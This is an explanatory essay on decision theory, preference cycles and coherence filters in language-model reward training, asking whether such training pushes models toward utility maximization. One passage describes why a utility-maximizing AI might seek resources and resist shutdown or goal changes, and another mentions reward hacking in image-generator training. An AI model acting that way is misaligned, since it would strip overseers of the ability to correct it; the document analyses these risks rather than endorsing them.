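# Does training on coherence-filtered preferences push models toward utility maximization?

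## Preferences, utility functions and the question

Developers train language models partly on comparisons between responses. A second model, called the judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the first model more likely to write the kind of response that wins. The judge's choices sometimes contradict each other, ranking response A over B, B over C and C over A. Some training methods therefore use a coherence filter, which removes or overrides contradictory judgments before they affect the reward, so that the reward follows a single ranking.

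In decision theory, an agent whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions behaves as though it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. This raises the question of whether a contradiction-free training signal pushes a model toward becoming such an agent. "Pushes" refers to selection pressure, which means that training favours models with some property because that property earns more reward. The answer depends heavily on what "consistent" means, since decision theorists use the word for several conditions, some far stronger than others.

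### Preference relations

A preference compares two options from an agent's point of view. The usual starting point is weak preference, written $A \succeq B$, which means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not. It is indifferent between them, written $A \sim B$, when both $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq A$ hold. For example, a traveller might strictly prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Amsterdam, and be indifferent between two identical hotels in Cardiff.

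Sometimes neither $A \succeq B$ nor $B \succeq A$ holds, and the agent then has a preferential gap. Gaps resemble indifference, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and may pick either option. The difference appears when one option is slightly improved. If one of the identical hotels adds a free breakfast, the traveller now strictly prefers it. But if the same traveller cannot rank a week in Bangkok against a week at home with a sister who rarely visits, adding a free breakfast to the Bangkok trip still leaves the traveller unable to rank them.

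Preferences are complete if they have no gaps, meaning that for any A and B, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example where completeness looks doubtful, comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. How demanding the condition is depends on what a preference is. On a view popular among economists, preferences are just dispositions to choose, so completeness holds automatically because the agent has to choose something. (The breakfast test suggests that a pattern of enough choices can still reveal a gap.) Most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgment that explains choices, and an agent can lack such a judgment about a pair of options.

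Transitivity requires that if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$. A traveller who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, must rank Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. The simplest violation is a preference cycle, a chain of strict preferences that leads back to its starting option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a collector comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. The collector finds each pair of boxes equal in every other respect, and so prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

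Preferences are acyclic when they contain no cycle $A_1 \succ A_2 \succ \dots \succ A_n \succ A_1$. This is a weaker condition than transitivity. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one a single grain sweeter than the last. A drinker who dislikes sweet coffee but cannot taste a one-grain difference is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet strictly prefers the first cup to the last. Transitivity fails because the indifference between neighbours does not extend to the first and last cups. The preferences are still acyclic, because every strict preference is for a cup with less sugar.

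### From an order to expected utility

An ordinal utility function gives each option a number so that $u(A) \geq u(B)$ exactly when $A \succeq B$. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if Cardiff is preferred to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 1000, 2 and 1.

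Because of that freedom, we can't use averages of ordinal utilities to tell which gamble an agent prefers. If one coin flip leads to options with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another to options with 0 and 5, the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second flip's average to 5, which is now the higher of the two.

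An expected-utility function avoids the problem because its numbers come from preferences over gambles. To place Bangkok on the scale, we adjust the odds of a lottery between the best destination, Cardiff, and the worst, Amsterdam, until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but everything else is fixed, so any two such functions for the same agent satisfy $u' = a u + b$ with $a > 0$.

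In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow a function of this kind. Let L, M and N be lotteries, and let $pL + (1-p)N$ be the compound lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Their theorem uses four axioms, which in a standard version run as follows:

- Completeness: for all L and M, $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$.
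- Transitivity: if $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$.
- Independence: if $L \succ M$, then $pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N$ for every N and every p with $0 < p < 1$. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change which side is better.
- Continuity: if $L \succ M \succ N$, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that $pL + (1-p)N \succ M \succ qL + (1-q)N$. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs everything else.

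The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(o_k),$$

where outcome $o_k$ has probability $p_k$. The domain matters: the axioms cover every lottery that one can build by mixing others.

Completeness and transitivity are familiar from the case without chance, but continuity and independence need examples. Someone who insists that no probability of death could be worth ten dollars is stating a preference that violates continuity, but if they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, they accept a small probability of death for that amount. The standard example for independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice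 is between 2,400 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people choose the certain 2,400 dollars the first time and the option with the 2,500-dollar prize the second time. The two choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice that amount is the same for both options, so independence requires the same answer both times and no expected-utility function fits these people's preferences.

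AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes maximizing expected utility as a decision-making strategy in which an agent assigns a value to each outcome, assigns probabilities to outcomes given each action, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The theorem gives only the conditions under which an observer can represent an agent's preferences as maximizing expected utility. It doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its choices, and researchers can check the conditions without looking inside the agent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) turned the four axioms into a set of tests for language models.

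### How a model learns from pairwise judgments

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three stages. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and turn them into scores. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, to make high-scoring responses more likely.

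In the original recipe, people made the comparisons, but a judge model can make them more cheaply. The judge is given instructions, a user's question and two responses, and it answers with A, B or a tie. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to give one overall verdict. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, pairwise judging by language models has become the de facto standard in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that feedback from people or models is still the main way to train on tasks where nobody can check an answer directly, as they could with a sum.

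The most common way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response i has a hidden score $r_i$, and that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by choosing parameters that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. It can then score responses that no judge has compared.

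Putting a single number on each response already has a consequence for cycles. For any three responses,

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0,$$

so the three differences cannot all be positive, and no assignment of scores makes A likely to beat B, B likely to beat C and C likely to beat A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) puts the point generally: scalar rewards impose a transitive structure on preferences, whether or not the original judgments had one.

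Some methods skip the reward model. One of the baselines in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) samples several responses to a prompt, compares every pair, and uses each response's win rate as its reward. With four responses and no contradictions or ties, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Reinforcement learning takes over from there. For a prompt x and a response y, the update to the model's parameters θ has the form

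$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes y in answer to x. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable, and Ψ measures how good y was. A positive Ψ makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm, Ψ is the response's score minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example with four responses, an update raises the probability of the top two and lowers that of the bottom two.

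A coherence filter removes conflicting comparisons before scores are computed from them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found preference cycles in 5 to 9 percent of evaluations by the judge models they tested. They built a filter that represents the verdicts as a graph and drops those that conflict with an overall ranking.

### The inference in four steps

The path from such a filter to a utility-maximizing model has four steps.

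1. The filter yields one consistent ranking. Once it has done its work, the remaining judgments on a set of responses no longer contradict one another, and the scores put the responses in a single order.
2. The ranking amounts to an expected-utility function. On this claim the scores do more than record which response comes first. They fix how the responses compare as prizes in a gamble.
3. Training passes that structure to the model's own choices. The ranking belongs to the judge, and it orders pieces of text. The claim is that a model rewarded by it comes to have consistent preferences itself, including in decisions that training never covered.
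4. A model whose choices fit a utility function acts to maximize it. A function that an observer could have written down as a summary of past choices now has to describe what the model is trying to bring about, in new situations as well as old ones.

The argument works only if every step is true. If each step has a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 24 percent chance. The conclusion could still be true for another reason. An older argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to it but together leave it worse off by its own preferences, so capable agents will tend to become consistent however they started.

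People who work on AI safety care about the answer because of how they expect a utility maximizer to behave. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a maximizer has reason to acquire them. It also has reason to resist correction, because being shut down or having its goals changed usually makes the outcomes it currently ranks highest less likely. The opposite disposition is called corrigibility, a system's capacity to cooperate with what its creators regard as corrective interventions. Lambert notes that utility functions built from preferences may come into tension with it.

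AI Impacts calls the pull toward consistency a "coherence force". It says this force may be too weak to matter in many cases, and that it might also act through an outside party with power over the agent, such as its creators. A coherence filter could be one such outside pressure, even if the developers who adopt it have no interest in utility theory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used a filter because they wanted a less noisy reward, and their models scored better on writing and chat benchmarks with it than with plain pairwise rewards.

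## How a filter turns contradictory judgments into a reward

In *Taming the Judge* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, describe a coherence filter that sits between the judge and the training algorithm. The filter converts the judge's verdicts on a group of responses into one number per response, which serves as the reward. The algorithm that updates the model stays the same. The paper first called the filter Deconflicted Graph Rewards, and a later revision renamed it Topological Consensus Rewards.

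### From verdicts to scores

For each prompt, the model in training writes several responses. The filter then works in five stages.

1. Build a graph. The judge compares every pair of responses, which takes 6 comparisons for four responses and 21 for seven. Each response becomes a node, and each verdict becomes an edge, an arrow from the winner to the loser. A tie adds no edge.
2. Put the nodes in order. The best order would contradict as few verdicts as possible, but nobody knows a fast way to find it for large groups. The filter uses a quick heuristic that Peter Eades and two co-authors published in 1993. Any response with no wins among those still unplaced goes to the back of the order, and any response with no losses goes to the front. When neither kind is left, the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses takes the next place from the front.
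3. Drop the backward edges, meaning the verdicts in which a later response beat an earlier one. Every remaining edge points forward, so no chain of edges can return to where it started.
4. Score each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, $s_i = \text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i$.
5. Normalize the scores within the group, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization, to get the quantity Ψ that scales the training update.

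If the verdicts contain no cycle, the second stage finds an order that agrees with all of them and the filter removes nothing.

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. D has no wins, so it goes last. Among the other three, each response has one win and one loss, and the heuristic has no basis for choosing between them. A program has to break the tie somehow, for instance by taking whichever response comes first in its list. If it takes A, the order is A, B, C, D. The only backward edge is C over A, and dropping it leaves scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3. Taking B or C first would have removed a different edge:

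| Response | No filter | Drop C over A | Drop A over B | Drop B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

No other rule could do better from the same verdicts. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same graph, so a rule that uses only the graph has to treat the three edges alike. If a program picks among them at random, A, B and C each score 1 on average, the same as without the filter.

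The choice still affects training. Without the filter, the normalized scores are about 0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D, so the update reinforces the first three responses equally. After the program drops the judgment that C is better than A, the scores are about 1.07 for A, 0.53 for B, 0 for C and −1.60 for D. The update then reinforces A twice as strongly as B and no longer reinforces C.

Some contradictions do give a reason to drop one verdict in particular. Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Every cycle in this graph includes D's win over A. Dropping that one verdict changes the scores of A, B, C and D from 1, 1, −1 and −1 to 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the structure of the graph justifies the new order. The heuristic can still miss that verdict. A and B have the same surplus of wins, and if the program starts with B, it drops two verdicts when one would have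 been enough.

In larger groups, the scores can also disagree with the order that produced them. For example, in a group of seven responses, responses 2 to 7 might each beat every higher-numbered response, while response 1 beats 2, 3 and 4 but loses to 5, 6 and 7. The heuristic puts response 1 last, dropping its three wins and keeping its three losses, including the one to 7. Response 1 then scores −3, and response 7, with one win and five losses, scores −4. The reward therefore ranks 1 above 7, the reverse of their order in the filtered graph.

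### Win rates already form an order

The natural comparison is with training on the same verdicts without a filter. For this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a response's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. They took the win rate from *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a method for training image generators. In that method, rewarding win rates instead of raw scores reduced a kind of reward hacking in which the generator drifted toward dark images.

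In the four-response example, the win rates are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. If there are no ties, a response that wins w of its G − 1 comparisons has wins minus losses equal to 2w − (G − 1). Win rates and unfiltered scores therefore differ only by a scale factor and a constant, and normalization removes both. For any group without cycles or ties, the filtered and unfiltered rewards are identical.

Like Bradley–Terry scores, win rates give each response a single number, so the reward cannot contain a cycle, with or without the filter. Converting the judgments to win rates turns the cycle among A, B and C into a three-way tie before training begins, and the filter replaces that tie with an order. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a more general form of the win-rate construction, in which each response's reward is the average of its pairwise scores against the rest of its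 group. Training on that reward is ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization.

An older piece of mathematics makes the point more precise. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a ranking method now known as HodgeRank. Write $Y_{ij} = 1$ if response i beats j, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. HodgeRank looks for scores whose differences match the verdicts as closely as possible, by minimizing

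$$\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i s_i = 0.$$

When the judge has compared every pair, the solution is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \neq i} Y_{ij},$$

which is wins minus losses divided by the size of the group. The method splits any set of verdicts into a part that some set of scores reproduces exactly and a leftover part made of cycles, and the leftover part has no effect on the scores. In the example, the scores are 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −3/4. The gap between D and each of the others is exactly 1, so the scores reproduce all three verdicts about D, and what they leave out is the cycle.

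So the plain win rate already gives the consistent scores that best fit the verdicts by least squares. This scoring method is known in voting theory as the Borda count. The filter approximates a different voting rule, Kemeny's, which selects the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Developers who add the filter are in effect switching voting rules, and both rules return an order even when the votes contain cycles.

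The same holds for methods that don't use group scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that methods in the style of reinforcement learning from human feedback, for all their variety, aim to condense pairwise comparisons into one scalar reward. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, may look like an exception, since it has no separate reward model and trains on pairs of responses directly. But it does so through an implied reward,

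$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model, usually from before training, and β is a positive constant. The implied reward measures how much more likely the response has become. For each pair, DPO minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the winner, $y^-$ is the loser and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

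Each response has one probability under each of the two models, so it has only one implied reward. If we train on A over B, B over C and C over A, once each, the total loss is lowest, at about 2.08, when the three rewards are equal. Setting A one point above B and B one point above C raises it to about 2.75, because the loss on C over A rises by more than the loss on the other two pairs falls. If we remove C over A, the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so the data determine the order of the rewards, but the size of the gaps depends on other training settings.

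### One group at a time

The filter orders the responses in each group separately, so it can detect a cycle only when all the responses in the cycle appear in the same group. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the model writes A and B in one group, B and C in another, and C and A in a third, no group contains the whole cycle. The filter then removes nothing, and training rewards A over B, B over C and C over A in turn.

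If response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, training can go around in circles. Suppose the model gives A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. Against a random response from the same model, C wins 60 percent of the time and loses 20 percent, so training favours C. Once C is common, B does best because it beats C, and once B is common, A does best because it beats B. Filtering would interfere with this cycle only in groups that contain all three responses, where it has to pick an order arbitrarily.

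A response's reward therefore depends on which other responses the model wrote, with or without a filter. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses such rewards. The win rates in a group always add to the same total, so one response can gain only if others lose, and no change to the model can raise the expected total. The group's effect on individual rewards still enters the update, and Group Relative Policy Optimization multiplies it by K/(K − 1) for a group of K, or 4/3 for a group of four. Filtered scores also have a fixed total, which is zero because each remaining verdict adds one win and one loss.

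The filter therefore produces a consistent order within each group but doesn't guarantee consistency across groups. An expected-utility function would have to give each outcome the same value whatever the alternatives.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measure contradictions as the share of prompts on which the judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle. They use RewardBench 2, a benchmark which pairs each prompt with one good response and three worse ones, so each graph has four nodes. The rate was 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that decided every pair by a coin flip would produce a cycle on 62.5 percent of prompts, since 40 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts contain one.

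Larger groups give a judge more chances to contradict itself. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten responses per question. Its verdicts contained cycles on 64 percent of the programming problems in one benchmark and 38 percent of the mathematics problems in another. A filter therefore has many more contradictions to handle when the groups are large. These figures don't show that GPT-4o is ten times less consistent than GPT-5.2, because a group of ten responses contains 120 sets of three, compared with 4 in a group of four.

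A judge can also have a low cycle rate without being accurate. One that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle, and neither would one that called every pair a tie. The first version of *Taming the Judge* reports a milder example, from testing one judge, Qwen3-32B, with four sets of instructions. When told to declare a tie whenever it had any doubt, the judge had a cycle rate of only 2.3 percent, but it picked the better response only 76.8 percent of the time. With the most accurate instructions, its cycle rate was 6.7 percent and its accuracy was 85.7 percent. Across the four sets, accuracy and cycle rate rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. There are only four data points, and ties probably explain much of the pattern, because a tie adds no edge and so cannot be part of a cycle.

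Ties also let some inconsistency through. If the judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie, its verdicts are not transitive. But they contain no cycle, so the measure doesn't count them and the filter leaves them unchanged.

### Training with and without the filter

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model with Group Relative Policy Optimization and the 8-billion-parameter model with a related method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization. They used 1,000 Chinese and English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Qwen3-32B as the judge. The paper's first version reported each method's best score at any point in two training runs, which tends to overstate the performance of methods whose scores fluctuate. The revised version used five random seeds.

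The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts in coding, mathematics and writing, on which GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The larger model's scores were:

| Reward | What happens to a cycle | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | It becomes a tie | 51.6 |
| Random removal | The program drops a random edge from each cycle it finds | 51.6 |
| Elo | Chess-style ratings, updated until they settle | 52.0 |
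| HodgeRank | It becomes a tie | 52.5 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | The program drops the backward edges | 52.9 |

The filter scored highest, 1.3 points above the win rate and 0.4 above HodgeRank, but the scores for the filter, the win rate, Elo and HodgeRank each varied by about one point between seeds. If that spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.6. The lead over the win rate would then be about two standard errors, which is suggestive, but the lead over HodgeRank could easily be chance.

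The HodgeRank result casts more doubt on the size of the effect. Because the judge compares every pair, HodgeRank's scores equal wins minus losses, divided by the group size. After normalization they match the win rate, except perhaps in how they count ties, yet the two rewards produced results 0.9 points apart. Either the treatment of ties matters a good deal or differences of this size can arise by chance. Both explanations make it harder to attribute the filter's 1.3 points to removing cycles.

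The random-removal row is the most informative about coherence. This method repeatedly finds a cycle and deletes one of its edges at random until no cycles remain, so its graphs are as consistent as the filter's. It scored the same as no filter, so a consistent graph is not enough by itself. If the filter does help, the benefit comes from which verdicts it drops. This fits the team's explanation that cycles are mainly random errors by the judge and that the filter finds them.

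The first version's experiments with different instructions also suggest that removing cycles is not what mattered. If it were, the filter should have helped most where the judge produced the most cycles. Its lead over the win rate was 0.6 points at a cycle rate of 6.7 percent, 1.5 at 6.3 percent, 1.1 at 5.7 percent and 0.6 at 2.3 percent. These figures show no clear trend, although so few runs could hide a real one.

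All of these numbers measure the quality of the trained model's responses, as do the other two benchmarks, MT-Bench for conversation and WritingBench for writing. None of them tests whether the trained model's choices between options contain cycles, so we can't tell from the results whether a model trained on filtered rewards has more consistent preferences than one trained on win rates.

### Several judges, or no judge

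Another way to deal with a symmetric cycle is to use more judges. Hu and colleagues' Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED) adds up the graphs of several judges, weighting each edge by the number of wins behind it. It then orders the nodes with a weighted version of the same heuristic, drops the backward edges, and ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining edges. It breaks ties alphabetically.

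Suppose one judge prefers A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle, and a second judge ranks A first, B second and C third. In the combined graph, A over B and B over C each have weight 2, while A over C and C over A each have weight 1. The order A, B, C contradicts a total weight of 1, and every other order contradicts at least 3. The second judge's ranking therefore gives a reason to drop C over A, which the first judge's verdicts alone did not.

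In their 2024 preprint, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu and colleagues mostly used PGED to pick the best of ten responses. With three small judges, it averaged 56.98 across five benchmarks, compared with 54.87 when they combined the judges but left the cycles in. A single much larger judge scored 53.07, or 55.02 with its cycles removed. They also fine-tuned two small models on responses that PGED had chosen as the best of eight for each instruction. Those models scored higher than models trained on randomly chosen responses, by 1.0 point for Llama-2-7B and 2.2 for Mistral-7B. The training experiment did not include a version that combined the judges without removing cycles, so it can't isolate the effect of the filter. The training data also included only the winning response for each instruction, with no information about how the other seven compared.

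Some methods start from a graph that never had cycles. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, introduces GraphDPO, which extends direct preference optimization from pairs to whole graphs. In its experiments, the model wrote eight responses per prompt. An automatic checker scored mathematics responses by whether the answer was correct and programming responses by the share of hidden tests they passed. Responses with equal scores form a layer, and edges run from each layer to every lower one. Because every edge runs from a higher score to a lower one, no cycle can arise and there is nothing to filter.

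The training loss for response i compares it with all the responses it beats:

$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log \sum_{k \in \{i\} \cup N(i)} e^{s_k},$$

where $s_i$ is the implied reward from DPO and N(i) is the set of responses in lower layers. The loss falls as $s_i$ rises relative to the rewards of the responses below it. With two responses, it reduces to the ordinary DPO loss.

Liu, Sun and colleagues call responses in the same layer tied or incomparable, but GraphDPO handles both cases the same way. Two programs that each pass a different half of the tests share a layer, with no edge between them. If one then passes one more test, it moves up and beats the other. If there were a preferential gap between them, such a small improvement would not make one preferred to the other, so GraphDPO in effect treats the two programs as equally good.

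On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GraphDPO reached 92.4 percent accuracy without using reference solutions, compared with 87.1 percent for DPO. On the programming benchmark it reached 72.9 percent, compared with 68.4 percent. GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, so those graphs have only two layers, and the gain can't come from a long chain of rankings. The team attributes part of the gain to not ranking tied responses against each other. A rival method that forces all eight responses into a strict order, including those with equal scores, reached 88.8 percent. Topological Consensus Rewards similarly breaks a three-way tie arbitrarily, although a tie between two correct answers is different from one produced by contradictory verdicts. Liu, Sun and colleagues didn't test GraphDPO on noisy human preferences, where contradictions would arise.

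## Are the removed cycles noise or real conflicts between standards?

Deleting a judge's verdicts requires some reason to think they are wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that the responses in a group have a true ranking and that cycles come from the judge's random mistakes about it. Deleting the mistakes would then recover the ranking. But cycles can also appear when a judge correctly applies several conflicting standards, and in that case there is no single ranking to recover.

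### Cycles as random error

In the noise model, n responses have a true order, and each verdict independently matches that order with probability p > 1/2. A wrong verdict places a worse response j above a better response i. If a third response k lies between them in the true order, the verdicts i over k and k over j are both correct with probability p², and they then form a cycle with the wrong one. A correct verdict can join a cycle only if another verdict in that cycle is wrong, so each third response completes a cycle with it with probability at most p(1 − p). When a wrong verdict reverses two responses from opposite ends of the ranking, almost every other response lies between them, so it joins about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as a correct verdict. This ratio is 1.5 when p is 0.6, 4 when p is 0.8 and 9 when p is 0.9.

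The argument is weaker for smaller mistakes. For two responses that are d places apart, the expected number of three-way cycles is

$$(d-1)\,p^2 + (n-1-d)\,p(1-p)$$

if the verdict is wrong, and

$$(d-1)(1-p)^2 + (n-1-d)\,p(1-p)$$

if it is correct. For neighbours in the ranking, d is 1 and the two numbers are equal, so cycles give no hint about which verdicts between neighbours are wrong. Judges presumably make most of their random mistakes on responses of similar quality, which are often neighbours. Those mistakes also do the least harm, because swapping two nearly equal responses changes little.

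Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked the theory by simulating verdicts on groups of 8 to 12 responses with a known true order, with p ranging from 0.70 to 0.90. Errors made up 85.2 percent of the verdicts the filter dropped, compared with 20.1 percent of all verdicts. The share of errors among dropped verdicts rose with group size, from 76.3 percent for groups of 8 to 91.6 percent for groups of 12.

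Every cycle in this simulation came from independent errors around a true ranking, so the simulation assumes the noise model rather than testing it. It shows that the filter can find such errors if they exist, but not that they cause a real judge's cycles.

The simulated groups were also much noisier than real ones. Cycles appeared in 98.9 percent of the simulated trials, compared with 5 to 9 percent of real groups of four. Under the noise model, the real rate corresponds to a p of about 0.97 or 0.98, so a group with a cycle usually contains just one error. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the single errors that create a cycle are ranking 3 over 1, 4 over 2 or 4 over 1. Either of the first two creates a symmetric three-way cycle, and the filter has a one-in-three chance of dropping the error. With 4 over 1, every cycle includes the error, so an ideal filter always drops it. On average, the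 dropped verdict is an error 5/9 of the time, or about 56 percent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give a range of 50 to 70 percent for the filter in practice. That is far better than deleting verdicts at random, but a filter working on groups of four still deletes a correct verdict nearly as often as a wrong one.

The cycle rate also limits how much of a judge's error can be random. Qwen3-32B, the judge in the training experiments, was wrong in 14.3 percent of its non-tied comparisons on RewardBench 2. If it erred independently at that rate on every pair, about a third of the four-response groups would contain a cycle, but only 6.7 percent did. Ties account for some of the difference, but most of the judge's mistakes must form a consistent, wrong ranking, as they would if it always favoured longer answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat such biases as separate from noise, and the filter does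 not remove them.

In one training experiment, they reversed a random verdict in each cycle instead of removing it. The resulting model scored 51.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6 for both random removal and no filter. They concluded that cycles reflect uncertainty more than firmly reversed judgments. But reversing a random verdict should do harm whether a three-way cycle comes from a single error, which leaves two correct verdicts, or from conflicting standards, in which case all three may be valid. The result therefore doesn't show which of the two causes real cycles. The 0.6-point difference is also smaller than the spread between seeds.

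The team acknowledges that real preferences can be intransitive, since one response may be more accurate and another more creative. They write that the filter may remove valid judgments when such conflicts cause most of the cycles. They suggest checking whether the same cyclic pattern recurs across many samples, since random errors would not produce a consistent pattern, but leave this to future work.

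### Cycles without errors

Suppose a judge cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and each standard gives a clean ranking of three responses:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

If the judge picks whichever response wins on more standards, its verdicts can form a cycle even when it applies every standard correctly. For example, A might beat B on accuracy and brevity, B might beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C might beat A on clarity and brevity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this problem to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull, who noticed it in church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalized it as the voting paradox.

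The judge's instructions in the filter experiments allow such conflicts because they list five criteria, weighted from 30 percent for factual accuracy down to 10 percent for handling ambiguity. A judge that scored each response on all five and added up the weighted scores would never produce a cycle, because each response would have one total, but it could produce one if it instead gave extra weight to whichever criterion stood out in a particular pair.

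Repeating each comparison many times would help distinguish random error from conflicting standards. If the errors are independent and p is above one half, the majority verdict on each pair eventually matches the true ranking and the cycles disappear. If the judge instead picks one of the three standards at random for each comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two thirds, so more repetition doesn't remove the cycle.

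Conflicting standards don't always produce a cycle in the majority verdicts. If the judge uses accuracy in 60 percent of comparisons and each of the other two standards in 20 percent, A beats B 80 percent of the time, B beats C 80 percent of the time, and A beats C 60 percent of the time. The majority verdicts match the accuracy ranking, even though 40 percent of the comparisons used a different standard. The percentages still give some evidence of the conflict, because A beats C less often than it beats B, despite ranking further above C.

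### Testing for a single ranking

Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition that detects this kind of pattern. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The condition then requires that

$$P(A \succ C) \geq \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}.$$

In the example with weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent, A would have to beat C at least 80 percent of the time to meet the condition, but it does so only 60 percent of the time.

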